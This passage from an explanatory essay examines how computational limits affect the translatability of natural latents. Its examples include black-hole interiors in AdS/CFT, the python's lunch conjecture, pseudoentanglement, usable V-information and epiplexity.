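The argument depends on the conjecture in step 2. Bouland and colleagues prove a classical toy version and sketch a quantum one, both in a "black-box" setting, where an algorithm may run the evolution but not inspect how it works. In the real theory, someone who knows the energy rule could look for traces of the shocks by measuring energies. Bouland and colleagues expect this to require far more copies of the state than measuring the volume does. They also mention that letting the dictionary depend on a state's history as well as on the state itself could avoid the conclusion, but this would change the nature of the duality.

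To apply their setup to natural latents, suppose two laboratories each receive many copies of the same boundary state. With unlimited computing power, either laboratory could work out whether the wormhole is long or short, so that fact is redundant across the two. If the conjecture is right, laboratories with realistic computers would see only noise, like the agent who compares two stretches of pseudorandom output.

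In his 2020 reply, Susskind accepts that the dictionary is highly complex and asks what this means for the Church–Turing thesis. An observer who falls into the black hole could soon detect a shock wave and learn from it that the wormhole was growing unusually slowly. Someone outside would need exponential time to learn this from the boundary state. Susskind therefore restricts the thesis to systems that can still communicate with the boundary, and predicts that nobody can efficiently get the answer back out through the horizon. His argument assumes that volume matches complexity and that unusually slow growth always leaves a detectable signal inside.

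The falling observer also can't efficiently share her readings with anyone outside the horizon, so in practice they can't serve as the common observables that the uniqueness theorem requires. Susskind expects attempts to write down an explicit encoding of the interior to fail. He thinks that such an encoding can exist, but that the computation needed to work it out grows exponentially.

### The python's lunch

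The cost of the dictionary may depend on where in the bulk you want to look. Imagine the bulk as a tube that leads inwards from the boundary. It narrows to a neck, widens into a bulge, and then narrows to a second, tighter neck. Brown, Gharibyan and colleagues (2019), in *The Python's Lunch*, name this shape after a snake that has just eaten. They conjecture that the cost of recovering information from beyond the outer neck grows roughly as

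exp[(S_bulge − S_neck) / 2],

where each S is a generalised entropy, which depends mainly on the area of the surface at that point.

The conjecture comes from tensor networks, toy models that build the map from bulk to boundary out of many small pieces. If the network contains a lunch, the map includes a step that keeps only the runs in which m particular qubits are all measured as 0. Running this step directly succeeds about once in 2ᵐ tries. A quantum search technique reduces the work to about 2^(m/2) steps. For m = 100, that is about 10¹⁵ steps instead of 10³⁰.

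Waddell and Xu (2026) prove in *Black holes as black boxes* that no method can do substantially better if the map uses a completely random circuit that the decoder can run forwards and backwards but not inspect. To recover even one bit with a success rate of two in three, the decoder must run the circuit at least 2^(m/2)/(36√2) times, which is about 22 trillion for m = 100.

Their proof doesn't cover circuits whose design is known, as it usually is in AdS/CFT. Waddell and Xu point out that one well-studied class, stabilizer networks, can be decoded efficiently despite the discarded runs. Nobody has proved the conjecture for realistic networks.

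Translation is much easier outside the outer neck. Engelhardt, Penington and Shahbazi-Moghaddam showed in *A World without Pythons would be so Simple* (2021) that simple operations on the boundary are enough to reconstruct quantities in that region. The review *Quantum complexity in gravity, quantum field theory, and quantum information science* (2025) describes the "strong" version of the conjecture, under which lunches are the only obstacle to efficient reconstruction. Lunches may be common, though. *Twirled Perfect Tensor Networks* (2026) notes that entanglement in the bulk can create a lunch even where the geometry has no bulge, if the set of possible bulk states is large enough.

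### When the geometry is unknown

These reconstruction methods assume you already know the shape of the bulk. In *Holographic pseudoentanglement and the complexity of the AdS/CFT dictionary*, Akers, Bouland and colleagues (2024) consider the case where you don't. They distinguish operator reconstruction (carrying out a given bulk operation from the boundary) from geometry reconstruction (working out the shape of the bulk from copies of an unknown boundary state).

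The second task may be hard even when the first is easy. By the Ryu–Takayanagi formula, finding areas in the bulk means measuring entanglement on the boundary. *Quantum Pseudoentanglement* (2022) had shown that states with little entanglement can be hard to distinguish from highly entangled ones, but left open whether this could hold for states with a bulk geometry. Akers and colleagues construct examples in tensor-network models. For any two geometries, they start with a boundary state for each and scramble both states in small overlapping patches, using operations chosen with a secret key. The patches are small enough that each state's entanglement still approximately matches its own geometry. But without the key, no efficient quantum algorithm can tell which geometry a state has, even from many copies.

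This result assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, even for a quantum computer. The states it uses also lack some properties of real boundary states. *Pseudoentanglement from tensor networks* (2024) separates two stages at which the difficulty could arise. An observer on the boundary must first learn how the state is entangled, then reconstruct the geometry from that entanglement.

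Akers and colleagues compare the gap between the two tasks with homomorphic encryption, which lets a company process its customers' encrypted data without being able to read it. They don't claim to have refuted the strong python's lunch conjecture. If the secret key counts as part of the bulk, lunches appear in their constructions. Fixing the key in advance would remove the lunches, but it would also remove the proof that the geometry is hard to find.

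Now return to the two bulk thermometers from the earlier discussion of AdS/CFT. Both theorists can determine the shared temperature in principle, but the boundary theorist's costs vary:

| Position of the thermometers | Geometry known | Geometry unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside the outer neck** | Cheap | Possibly infeasible |
| **Inside a lunch** | Exponential, if the conjecture is right | At least as high |

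### Usable information

One way to bring computing limits into the theory is to measure information relative to a class V of allowed predictors, such as all neural networks of a certain size. Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed this in 2020. Their conditional entropy, H_V(Y | X), is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V can achieve when it predicts Y from X. Surprise is −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave to the true value. The usable information X gives about Y is how much knowing X lowers this minimum. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

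Usable information can depend on direction. Suppose V contains only fast predictors in the version of the seed example where X1 is the seed itself. They can't predict any of the 1,000 output bits without the seed, but they can compute all of them with it. The seed therefore gives 1,000 bits of usable information about the output, while the output gives essentially none about the seed. Ordinary mutual information is 128 bits in both directions.

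A uniqueness theorem survives if we adapt both conditions. The following argument is a new derivation and doesn't come from Xu and colleagues:

1. *Usable redundancy:* predictors in V can find Λ′ from X1 alone and from X2 alone.
2. *Usable mediation:* if a predictor in V already has Λ, adding X1 doesn't improve the best possible prediction of any feature of X2 that V can compute.
3. By usable redundancy, Λ′ is such a feature of X2. A predictor with both Λ and X1 can find it exactly, by ignoring Λ and using X1.
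4. By usable mediation, X1 adds nothing to Λ here. A predictor in V must therefore be able to find Λ′ from Λ alone, so H_V(Λ′ | Λ) = 0.

This result guarantees a translation that a predictor in V can carry out. If Alice's and Bob's latents both satisfy the two conditions, such a predictor can translate each latent into the other.

In the earlier example of the machine with two displays, N satisfies both adapted conditions, but the primes fail usable redundancy because no fast predictor can find them from a display. When X1 is the seed and X2 is the output, the natural latent for fast predictors is the output, because they can compute it from the seed or read it off the right display. When the seed is hidden, the natural latent for fast predictors is a constant.

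But uniqueness now depends on V. If Bob has more computing power than Alice, his larger class of predictors may reveal connections that hers can't. As long as his latent mediates for his class, he can work out her natural latent from it, but she may not be able to work out his.

Usable mediation can also be very hard to verify, because it requires ruling out every predictor in V. In the hidden-seed example, if a constant mediated for all fast predictors, that would mean the generator is secure, which nobody can currently prove. For a small class, such as linear predictors, the condition can be tested on data.

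### Epiplexity and program length

In 2026, Marc Finzi and colleagues proposed a different measure for observers with limited computing power. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit, and choose the one that minimises the program's length plus the number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. That program's length is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure the observer can learn. The bits that encode the data count as noise. Pseudorandom output has little epiplexity because a limited observer can't find its structure.

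Epiplexity measures how much structure there is, but not which structure. Suppose a dataset contains two unrelated patterns, and a program needs 60 seconds to use either one. With a limit of 100 seconds, it can use only one. If the two patterns save the same number of bits and need programs of the same length, Alice's best program may use the first pattern and Bob's the second. Their epiplexities are equal, but neither program captures the pattern the other uses. A uniqueness theorem would need further conditions on what the two programs share, and the definition of epiplexity doesn't supply them.

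The Solomonoff-based version of natural latents uses the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Program lengths add in almost the same way as entropies, so a uniqueness result carries over with small corrections. But program length, like entropy, ignores running time. A program that factors N by trying every possible divisor is only a few lines long, so the primes are very close to N by this measure, even though the program would never finish in practice.

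Another problem with this version is that the length of the shortest program is uncomputable, meaning that no procedure can find it for every string. In the entropy version, agents with a finite probability table can at least check the conditions directly.

Adding a time limit breaks the addition rules. In the version of the example with a visible seed, a fast program needs about 128 bits to produce the output, with or without the seed, apart from the short code for the generator. Given the output, it needs about another 128 bits to produce the seed, because it can't recover the seed from the output within the time limit. Adding the length for the output to the length for the seed given the output therefore gives about 256 bits, although producing both together takes only about 128. The proof based on usable information avoids this problem because it doesn't use the addition rules.

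### Translation in principle

None of these examples contradicts the original theorem, because Wentworth and Lorell promise translation only in principle and leave the agents to find it. A proof that a translation exists is useful even without a method for finding it. When a natural latent exists, it at least makes sense to look for a translation, whereas in the second ticket table Alice lacks the information to determine Bob's latent, however fast her computer is.

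Many natural latents are also easy to compute. You can find the temperature of a gas by averaging molecular energies, and estimate the bias of a coin by counting heads. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems that have to pass predictions through a narrow channel to settle on natural latents, because these are the smallest variables that carry the information needed. But a narrow channel doesn't favour latents that are easy to compute. For example, it doesn't favour N over its pair of primes, because both fit in about 2,048 bits.

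Wentworth and Lorell suggest translation between humans and AI as a possible application. Under the theorem's premises, either side can make a concept translatable by choosing a natural latent. As with the two displays, this guarantees that the other side has the necessary information, but not that it can extract the concept quickly.

The defence works fully for the factoring example, where Alice and Bob agree about the displays. It is weaker for the hidden seed example, because the agents' limits affect the premise as well as the translation. A limited agent and an unlimited one can examine the same strings for as long as they like and still disagree about whether the two parts have anything in common.
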